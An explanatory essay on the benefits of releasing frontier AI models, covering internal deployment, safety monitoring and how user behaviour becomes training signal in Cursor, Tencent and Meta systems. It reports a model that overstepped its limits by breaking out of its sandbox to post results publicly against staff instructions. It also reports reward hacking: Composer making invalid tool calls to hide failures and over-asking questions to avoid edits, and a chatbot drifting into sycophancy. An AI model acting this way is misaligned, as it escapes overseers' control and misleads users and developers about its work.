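# Deployment feedback, user data and recruiting as benefits of releasing frontier AI models

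## What releasing a frontier model means, and what keeping it in-house means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. They can offer each new model to anyone who signs up or pays, or keep it for their own staff and for the AI agents that do a growing part of their research. So far they have usually used each model in-house first, then released it. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each used the underlying models internally for months before releasing them to the public, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased systems.

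Revenue is the most obvious reason to release a model. OpenAI in particular has long argued that release also teaches the lab things it could not have learned alone. Users run into failures that the developer's tests missed, and the lab can use their behaviour as training data. A well-known product may also help the lab hire researchers and reassure investors. How far these benefits require a public launch depends on what the lab already knows by launch day, which is easiest to see by following one model through to its release.

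### One model from training to launch

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026. The company trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, its largest run to date, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such a model is first trained to predict enormous quantities of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The grader can be a program that checks an answer, a person, or another AI model that compares the behaviour with a written set of principles. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), warned that the result depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Real requests show labs which situations to cover, which is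 one reason labs care about them.

When training ends, the lab knows how the model performs on the lab's own tests. It then gives the model to its staff, which is called internal deployment. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that some models are later released to the public and others may never be. The time between first staff use and public release is called the release lag. For GPT-4 it was six months.

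OpenAI was more careful with Astra than it had been before. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the launch document on testing and risks, lists alignment tests that could block staff use altogether, then a period of restricted access, and only then wider availability as a coding agent. Automated monitors watched every session in which the model used tools and alerted people who could stop the work. The monitoring that customers now get is based on this internal system. OpenAI could also test Astra on a large body of real work before any customer used it. In a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

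Staff use can also reveal unexpected behavior. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work unattended for very long periods. Employees told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and posted the results there. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole run of actions, and then let a limited group of staff back in. No outside users were involved. But a lab's employees are not representative of the public. They spend their days writing code and running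 experiments, and few of them ask the company's model about everyday problems such as contesting a parking fine.

Outside testers come next, and they get little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before Anthropic launched it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists the institute among Astra's testers, along with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and the security firm Gray Swan, which tried to hijack the model with malicious instructions planted in outside material. These testers bring methods the lab may lack, but they mostly test for dangerous capabilities and bad conduct, the subjects OpenAI listed for its GPT-5 assessments. A week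 of such tests reveals little about how well the model does ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

A limited release can give a developer judgements of its model's work from people who do that work for a living. OpenAI opened Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, having also released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes testimonials from firms that tried the model early. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, found that Astra identified assumptions the record didn't support. Jane Street, a trading firm, found that Astra's code needed fewer rounds of correction. OpenAI chose these testimonials for a launch page, so they don't show how often Astra failed.

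Over the following days, OpenAI released the model publicly to subscribers on paid ChatGPT plans and to developers through an API. Price and quotas still limited access. Notebookcheck reported that, in the ordinary chat window, the $100-a-month plan allowed 50 Astra messages a week and the $200 plan allowed 200. Some large customers can also arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data. The number of users therefore overstates how much data a launch brings in.

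The lab does get variety from the public. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations that users had with its earlier models, choosing cases those models handled badly, and it ran Astra through these tests before launch.

### Hosted models and published weights

Astra's customers send requests to servers and get answers back. Astra keeps secret the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

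*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer of a hosted model can monitor it, limit how fast people use it and cut off a customer who abuses it. The developer can do little or none of that when people run a model on their own machines. The paper also distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers.

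For a lab weighing the benefits of release, the most important factor here is who holds the records of conversations. Whoever runs the model keeps them, so a lab that wants usage data from a release needs to host the model itself. Publishing the weights may still bring a developer fame, goodwill and bug reports from outsiders.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems one after another, observing what happens, and applying the lessons to the next. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), says the strategy grew out of the company's worry about publishing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 model. He now calls that worry misplaced.

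OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early full statement of the case for deployment feedback, and it uses the phrase "continuous iteration". OpenAI had begun giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. Its staff had prepared above all for political disinformation, but they went on to stop hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The staff had also capped the length of generated texts because they expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on violations.

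This is good evidence that developers learn things from use that they don't learn from forecasting, but much weaker evidence for *public* release. GPT-3 started as a private beta, the pilots involved small numbers of customers, and OpenAI had only recently dropped its waiting list when it published the lessons, so much of what it learned came from a limited release. The 2026 incident with the long-running model is a stronger example, since OpenAI cites it as a vindication of iterative deployment although only employees had access to the model.

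The doctrine's second argument is about society. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. Gradual release would give the public and governments time to adapt and write rules, with "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". In his April 2026 statement, Altman mostly emphasizes this argument, saying that society has to encounter each level of capability and work out how to live with it, which takes time and direct experience with the technology. He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. The social argument requires wide access to the models, or at least wide knowledge of what they can do. But the benefits go to everyone, including rivals, and do not in themselves improve the lab's next model.

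A dispute in March 2025 showed that the doctrine does not settle who has to prove what before the next release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's move away from seeing AGI as a single sudden moment and towards seeing it as continuous progress. Miles Brundage, the first-named author of the 2022 lessons and by then a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the cautious, staged release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment, and that the new text tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Both sides accepted release in steps, so an appeal to learning by doing does not resolve their disagreement.

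OpenAI also has a commercial version of the argument. Its newsletter describes a flywheel in which broad access brings scale, scale opens up new lines of business, and the income pays for computing power and research, which produce better models for more people. User data is not part of this loop, but Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, mention "learning from how people used" the systems when they explain what becoming a product company meant. Earning income and learning from users are separate mechanisms that are easy to confuse, and they call for different evidence. If most of the benefit comes from the income, a lab with other funding loses little by holding a model back.

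### The ledger

The argument for releasing a frontier model is that the developer gains usage data (records of what people ask, what the model does and how they respond), reports of failures, signal for further training, recruits who want to work on a product people know, and the confidence of investors. In exchange, the developer gives up computing power, secrecy and exclusive use of the model.

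The simplest drawback of releasing a model is that serving customers uses computing power that could otherwise run experiments. Monitoring the released model uses more. OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to every outside session in which Astra uses tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power.

Releasing a model weakens secrecy because its answers reveal information about it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model picks up much of the original's behaviour and is often far smaller. Labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also try it by asking a public model a great many questions and training on the answers. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, it hid the reasoning from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to avoid any pressure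 to train the reasoning to look presentable, which would have made it less useful for monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation. Ideas leak as well. The stray GitHub post of 2026 contained a new training technique, and although OpenAI closed the post quickly, six successive record-setting entries on that benchmark cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing at the time.

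Among the benefits of keeping a model in-house, exclusive use has grown the most. If a model speeds up AI research, selling it speeds up competitors' research too, and AI Frontiers asks why a company would do that. The gain may be large. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a mean fourfold rise in productivity among its own staff from its Mythos Preview model. Such figures are one reason some researchers expect labs to keep their strongest models in-house.

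### The marginal benefit of release

The credit side is easy to inflate, because an established lab almost never chooses between releasing a model and having no product. The quantity that should decide the matter is the marginal benefit of release: what the lab gains from releasing this model now, over and above what a weaker, later or limited release would bring. If *B* stands for the benefit to the lab,

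$$\text{marginal benefit} = B(\text{this model, public, now}) - B(\text{best alternative}).$$

Suppose a lab has 400 million users on its current model, and publicly launching a new one would attract 20 million more. The launch would add only the data from the 20 million newcomers, plus whatever existing users do differently with a stronger model, such as giving it longer jobs and running into failures that the old model never got far enough to produce. If a trial with a thousand companies would have exposed most of those failures, the lab shouldn't credit the launch with finding those. It should likewise count only the increase in the launch's downsides, since the old model was already using processors and could already be distilled.

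If the developer keeps the model in-house and a competitor launches something better in the same month, some of the 400 million users will leave, and the developer will lose their data and subscriptions. Keeping those users is therefore also a benefit of release, even though the number of users would not change.

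## How users' behaviour becomes training signal

A developer that launches a new model and keeps its users also keeps the records they produce, but it needs six steps to change the model using those records. First, its software logs what the user asked, what the model did and what the user did next. Second, the developer filters out records it can't or shouldn't use. It then converts each remaining record into a form usable for training, usually a number called the reward, sometimes a corrected answer for the model to imitate. The training procedure updates the model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The developer tests the new version for damage and, if it passes, deploys it to users, whose reactions start the next round.

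The main difficulty is choosing the reward. Users can rate a response by clicking a thumbs-up button, but this interrupts them and few do it. Developers therefore rely on implicit feedback, inferring users' judgements from behaviour such as keeping an edit or rephrasing a request. Code editors are a good source of this feedback because programmers act on almost everything the model produces.

Engineers at Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, have described its training loops in unusual detail. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The engineers wrote about both loops below under the old name.

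### Autocomplete and the reward for silence

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor's Tab made too many suggestions nobody wanted. Sometimes even a perfect model can't predict from the code so far what the programmer will do next, and then it should suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter that blocked any suggestion scoring below 15%. The score was based on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing.

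It did this through the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The average reward is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, which is better than the 0 for silence. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so silence is better. For any threshold *t*, a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection gives an average of *p* − *t*. Tab only has to act in whatever way earns more reward, without ever stating a probability. Cursor's production reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the length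 of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

To train on these rewards, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. Tab's weights, written θ, determine a probability π for each possible action *a* (a particular suggestion, or none) in each state *s* of the programmer's code. Training tries to raise the average reward, *J*(θ). The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the weights:

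$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; R(s,a)\big].$$

The term with the logarithm is the small change in the weights that would make action *a* more likely. The reward *R* sets the strength and direction of that change. An accepted suggestion has a reward of 0.75, which makes it more likely to be repeated, and a rejected one has a reward of −0.25, which makes it less likely. Making no suggestion has a reward of zero, so it causes no change itself, but it becomes more common as rejected suggestions become rarer. Tab's choices must also be partly random, because if it never makes a suggestion in some situation, there is no data on whether programmers would have accepted it.

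The formula averages over actions that the current model takes. After a single update, Cursor has a slightly different model, and the existing logs record what the previous one did. Engineers call data from the current model on-policy, and the only way to get it is to deploy the new version to users. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. This need for on-policy data adds to the marginal benefit of release, because a lab that sells an older model and keeps its new one in-house will have logs from the wrong model for this kind of training, however many it collects.

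The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model had made 100 suggestions and programmers had accepted 30, the new one would make 79 in the same situations and programmers would again accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Programmers therefore got roughly as much useful code as before with fewer interruptions, mostly because the model had become better at choosing when to make a suggestion.

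### Training a coding agent every five hours

Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer well but is poor at reproducing the person using it. Developers change their minds and give vague instructions. Using a model to imitate them introduces errors, which training on live sessions avoids.

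Cursor starts each round with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Software in the editor turns what users did into signals, and Cursor's servers turn the signals into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the weights and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can update Composer several times a day.

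Updating the model quickly keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Rewards from live use are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to see any progress even with fresh data. Stale data would make progress harder to see and would make it easier to over-optimise, or keep strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, in which it gave different users different versions and compared their behaviour. With Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell the most, by 10.3%. If users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and they don't separate the effect of one round from that of many. A company that can repeat such gains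 often may still benefit a lot.

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. One came from how Cursor filtered the data. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every record that contained an invalid call. An invalid call therefore kept a failure out of the data, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

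In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of sessions with edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

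Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. This is only partly convincing, because it depends on the reward capturing what users want. They state this condition themselves, and neither of their examples met it. The users who got a question instead of an edit may well have been annoyed, but engineers watching a chart, rather than the users' annoyance, stopped the training from going wrong.

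### Learning from the code that people leave behind

A rejected suggestion indicates that the model was wrong, but not what it should have written. Programmers usually then write the correct code themselves, and the model's developer can collect it. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* with CodeBuddy, a coding assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the text immediately before and after the cursor, then tracks the file as the programmer types. It treats the edit as unfinished while both pieces of text remain and the cursor stays between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, Echo treats the text now between them as the suggestion the model should have made.

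This raw answer is usually too long, because people keep writing after the point where they needed help. A larger language model cuts it down to the part that would have been useful at that moment. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords, personal data and cases where it is unclear whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Dong and colleagues kept one example of correct silence for every ten examples with code, since a higher share made the model suggest code too rarely. They also reduced the number of very short completions, such as closing brackets, which the model already handled. Finally, they fine-tuned the model, training it further to reproduce the cleaned-up answers.

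Over five months, while the team improved this pipeline, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The AI's share of all code rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. These figures compare one month with another, so other changes over the period may have contributed.

CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users who each made an average of 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million requests in total. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Most of the work went into choosing and cleaning examples, but more data also helped. In a separate test on Python code, quality kept improving as the team went from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

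Those 10,000 users worked at Tencent Cloud, so the data came from inside the company. When Tencent gave the model to external users, their acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, with gains in every major programming language. For code completion, a company with enough programmers can therefore gather the signal from internal deployment and train a model that also suits outsiders. Few AI labs employ that many programmers, and programmers elsewhere resemble Tencent's more than the general public does. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of a company gaining, without a release, a benefit that people usually credit to release.

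The quality of Echo's training signal also depends on its users' standards. Programmers under time pressure leave quick fixes in their code, and the system can't easily distinguish these from good solutions. Dong and colleagues expect this to matter more as models improve, because a better model has less to learn from a programmer's hasty work.

### Hearts in a chat window

Chatbot conversations rarely produce a signal as clear as working code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train on one of the few clear reactions available at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a message to add a heart, or Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds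 of still being active in the second week.

Hearts were too rare for Meta to wait for one every time it wanted to score an answer, so it trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would react. It used a million training examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Meta could therefore use the reward model to check a new chatbot before launch, even without using it to train the chatbot.

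The team then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot. All three got rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also got a reward for predicted hearts, one with a low weight and one with a higher weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the low weight and by 28% with the higher one, from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. The estimate for the low weight is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

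The extra hearts came at a price:

| | No heart reward | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In the worst cases it said goodbye turn after turn, to users who had typed gibberish or had only just said hello. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The reward model gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom give them hearts, and filtering the data barely helped. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

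The improvement was mainly in tone, which became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues concluded that hacks of this kind limit how heavily Meta can train on hearts, and suggested rewarding hearts only in answers that already score well for helpfulness.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how Meta trained engaging chat characters, reports a similar experience with a wider set of signals. Models that predicted a thumbs-up, or whether the user would continue the conversation, were useful for comparing chatbots but failed as direct training targets. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and this recreated the sycophancy ChatGPT was already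 known for. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, draw far more positive reactions than others, so the reward model could predict reactions well from the topic alone, regardless of the answer's quality. Meta ended up using the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tries to make such hacks visible by predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. If one behaviour rises while the others worsen, the developer can see which one the model is exploiting and change its sign in the reward.

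### What people write next

Users also react in words, by pointing out mistakes, asking for a shorter version or repeating an instruction that the model ignored. These messages contain much more information than a heart reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. By their count, 26.5% of users' messages retried an earlier request and added feedback. After the fifth turn, 83% did so. Only 1.25% of all messages were praise.

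Jin and colleagues used these complaints to build pairs of answers. They gave a small Llama model an answer that had disappointed a user, together with the user's next message, and had it write a better one. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's tastes, based on their earlier conversations. To test the trained model, they had a stronger model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones and judge which the user would prefer.

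The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons. After training on rewrites guided by feedback, it won 52.0%, or 54.9% when given the summary of the user's tastes. Jin and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites made without the user's feedback, which won 46.3%. About 70% of the improvement from 32.5% to 52.0% came from having the model try again on real requests, and the rest came from the feedback. The feedback mainly helped the model fit its answers to individual people, and it added almost nothing on two standard tests of instruction-following, where the scores with and without it were 35.2% and 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 51.2 and 50.0 on Arena-Hard.

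Filtering mattered more than the feedback. Using a reward model to throw out bad rewrites increased the gains on the two kinds of test from 2.5 and 3.3 points to 23.4 and 17.7. Variety also helped, since data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten heavy users.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to use follow-ups without a reward model or rewriting. The method, self-distillation, works because a model can often answer better once the user's complaint is in its context. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a plain yes or no. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet. The user repeats that the answer should be yes or no only.

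The training procedure now shows the model the user's complaint and asks how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. It compares this with the token's probability when the model hasn't seen the complaint. The signal for each token is

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{token, with the complaint in view})}{P(\text{token, without it})}.$$

In both cases the model's input also includes the conversation so far and the part of the answer before the token. Suppose the model gives the first needless word a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.03 with it. Then *A* is log 0.05, or about −3, and training makes that word much less likely. The probability of "yes" stays the same or rises when the complaint is included, so training leaves it alone or makes it more likely. When the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an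 email, the two probabilities are almost the same and little changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. Training the same model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.7% but lowered its score on hard prompts to 13.4. A smaller Qwen model trained on the selected conversations gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but did worse on hard prompts than before.

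The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. On-policy data would have been better in theory. The result suggests that old logs keep some value for new models, which lowers the marginal benefit of release for a lab that already has many logs. However, the method has no built-in defence against users who steer the model towards bad behaviour, and it trains the model on follow-ups that push for rule-breaking answers as it would on any others.

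### When the content of feedback made models worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a less encouraging result. The three New York University researchers collected conversations in which the user had been dissatisfied, from WildChat and from LMSYS, a set of chats from a site where people compare models. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote new answers to the same requests. In one condition it saw only the request. In the other it also saw the first answer and the user's complaint. The researchers trained two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people for the purpose, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. With the WildChat data, they scored as follows:

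| Model and test | Trained without the complaint | Trained with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, short questions | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, short questions | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, complex questions | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, complex questions | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped on short questions but did harm on complex ones. The LMSYS data also did harm on complex questions, and it helped less on short ones, where one of the two models gained nothing. Concentrating on conversations that had gone wrong didn't help on complex questions, where new answers to randomly chosen requests worked slightly better.

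Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The requests in WildBench are mostly clear and complete, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may stop following such requests exactly. If this is right, the models did learn something about intent from the signal, but they scored lower on the test because they applied it to requests that didn't need it.

The study by Jin and colleagues disagrees with this one less than the headline results suggest. Jin and colleagues filtered heavily and trained on comparisons between a worse and a better answer, while the New York researchers had their models imitate the new answers. In Jin's study, users' words helped most clearly on a test of personal preference and hardly at all on standard benchmarks. Neither study gives much reason to expect that complaints from ordinary users will make a model better at difficult work.

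### Why the signal is noisy

A missing reaction doesn't show whether a user liked an answer. In Meta's data, 999 of every 1,000 messages got no heart, and the reward model counted all of those as negative examples, although many of the users were probably satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negatives as one of two basic problems with implicit feedback. The other is selection bias, since neither the people who react nor the answers they react to are a random sample. Meta's hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns what people like in those conversations and may apply it to a question about tax.

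Users can praise a model for responses its developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw users congratulating a model for answering something it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts at jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, where people used the model for everyday tasks, praise more often followed a good answer to a demanding request. Developers therefore need to treat the same praise differently depending on who the users are and why they are using the model.

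Even finding the feedback is hard. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, then used GPT-4o-mini to label the same conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages the researchers had marked as feedback, and 61% of those it flagged were correct. Jin and colleagues' percentages for WildChat also come from an automatic classifier, the larger GPT-4o, so they are best read as approximate.

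### Manners and hard problems

Users know best what they wanted, including whether an answer was too long, whether the tone was right and whether a suggestion came at a bad moment. Live data have clear effects on these points: Meta's chatbot became warmer, Cursor Tab interrupted less, and the models that learned from follow-ups got better at fitting their answers to the person. Users' behaviour also contains information about when a model should ask a question, but developers have had trouble extracting it. Cursor's reward produced too many questions and Meta's produced too few.

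Users are much less reliable judges of whether a difficult answer is correct. Someone who asks for a proof because they can't write one often can't check it either, and may thank the model for a wrong proof that is confidently worded. Jin and colleagues reported that feedback from simulated users raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulation used 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps, and the simulated user pointed out where the error was. This shows that accurate feedback improves reasoning even when it doesn't include the correct answer, but not that the public supplies such feedback.

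Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built a later version of its agent from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first trained the model further on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks, with rewards for the quality of each solution. The score on CursorBench rose from 36.0 for Kimi to 61.3 for Composer 2. That can't be compared directly with a 2.28% rise in kept edits, but it's fairly clear that most of the agent's programming skill came from Kimi and this further training rather than from users' behaviour. Cursor also wrote rewards by hand for some of the agent's behaviour, including a penalty for making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

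Cursor still drew on knowledge of real use in this training by choosing tasks to match what its customers commonly do. But the tasks in CursorBench come from its own engineers' coding sessions. They have vaguer instructions than public tests and need much larger changes to the code, with a median of 181 lines compared with 7 to 10 in public tests. A developer can learn a good deal about realistic work from its staff, at least when the work is programming.

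Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. This would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging a finished job. If an agent works for eight hours before anyone looks at the result, Cursor, with its five-hour cycle, may have replaced that version before the user responds. Dong and colleagues add that when a project lasts days or weeks, it is hard to work out by the end which of the agent's many contributions made the result good or bad.

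## Whether more users give a lasting data advantage

Even a noisy signal could be very useful to the developer that collects the most of it. In a loop called the data flywheel, a better model attracts more users, their behaviour provides more training data, and the data make the next model better. If this loop is strong enough, a lab that keeps a model in-house could fall behind and never catch up. But extra data may barely improve the model, and a better model may attract few extra users, either of which would slow the flywheel.

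### A stock that goes stale

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, write the data side of the loop as one equation:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \eta Q - \mu D.$$

*D* is a developer's stock of useful training data, *dD/dt* is its rate of change, and *Q* is usage. Each unit of usage yields an amount η (eta) of useful data after filtering and cleaning. A share μ (mu) of the stock goes stale each period because users start asking for different things. The stock stops changing when the inflow equals the loss, at *D* = ηQ/μ.

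Suppose users have a billion conversations a month with a lab's models, the lab gets one useful example from every thousand, and its data go stale at a rate of 10% a month. The lab adds a million examples a month. Its stock of fresh examples levels off at 10 million, because at that size it also loses a million a month. A newcomer that attracts as many users but starts with no data would reach 70% of that level within a year. If the first lab stopped collecting altogether, half its stock would go stale in about seven months.

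An early start therefore gives little lasting advantage in this model. A lab stays ahead only by having more users now or by getting more out of each conversation. A rival with half the users can match it by doubling η, which takes engineering rather than more users. There seems to be plenty of room for that, since Tencent's team trained its code assistant on less than 2% of one day's requests. One obstacle, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, is that a single message can mix a correction, a preference and a new request, or give the model no reliable target. *Feedback by Design* (2026) argues that users would give fuller and clearer feedback if the interface helped them to.

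The equation also suggests that a lab with many customers loses little data by delaying one release, because *Q* keeps coming in from the older model. The delay does lower η, since logs of the older model's behaviour are less useful for training the new one.

### When one developer would take the whole market

To find out whether the loop ends in monopoly, Zhang and Zhang add customers who choose among *N* competing developers. By their analysis, a small lead keeps growing if

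$$\frac{\eta Q^*}{\mu D^*}\cdot\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\cdot\gamma(1-\alpha) > \delta_2.$$

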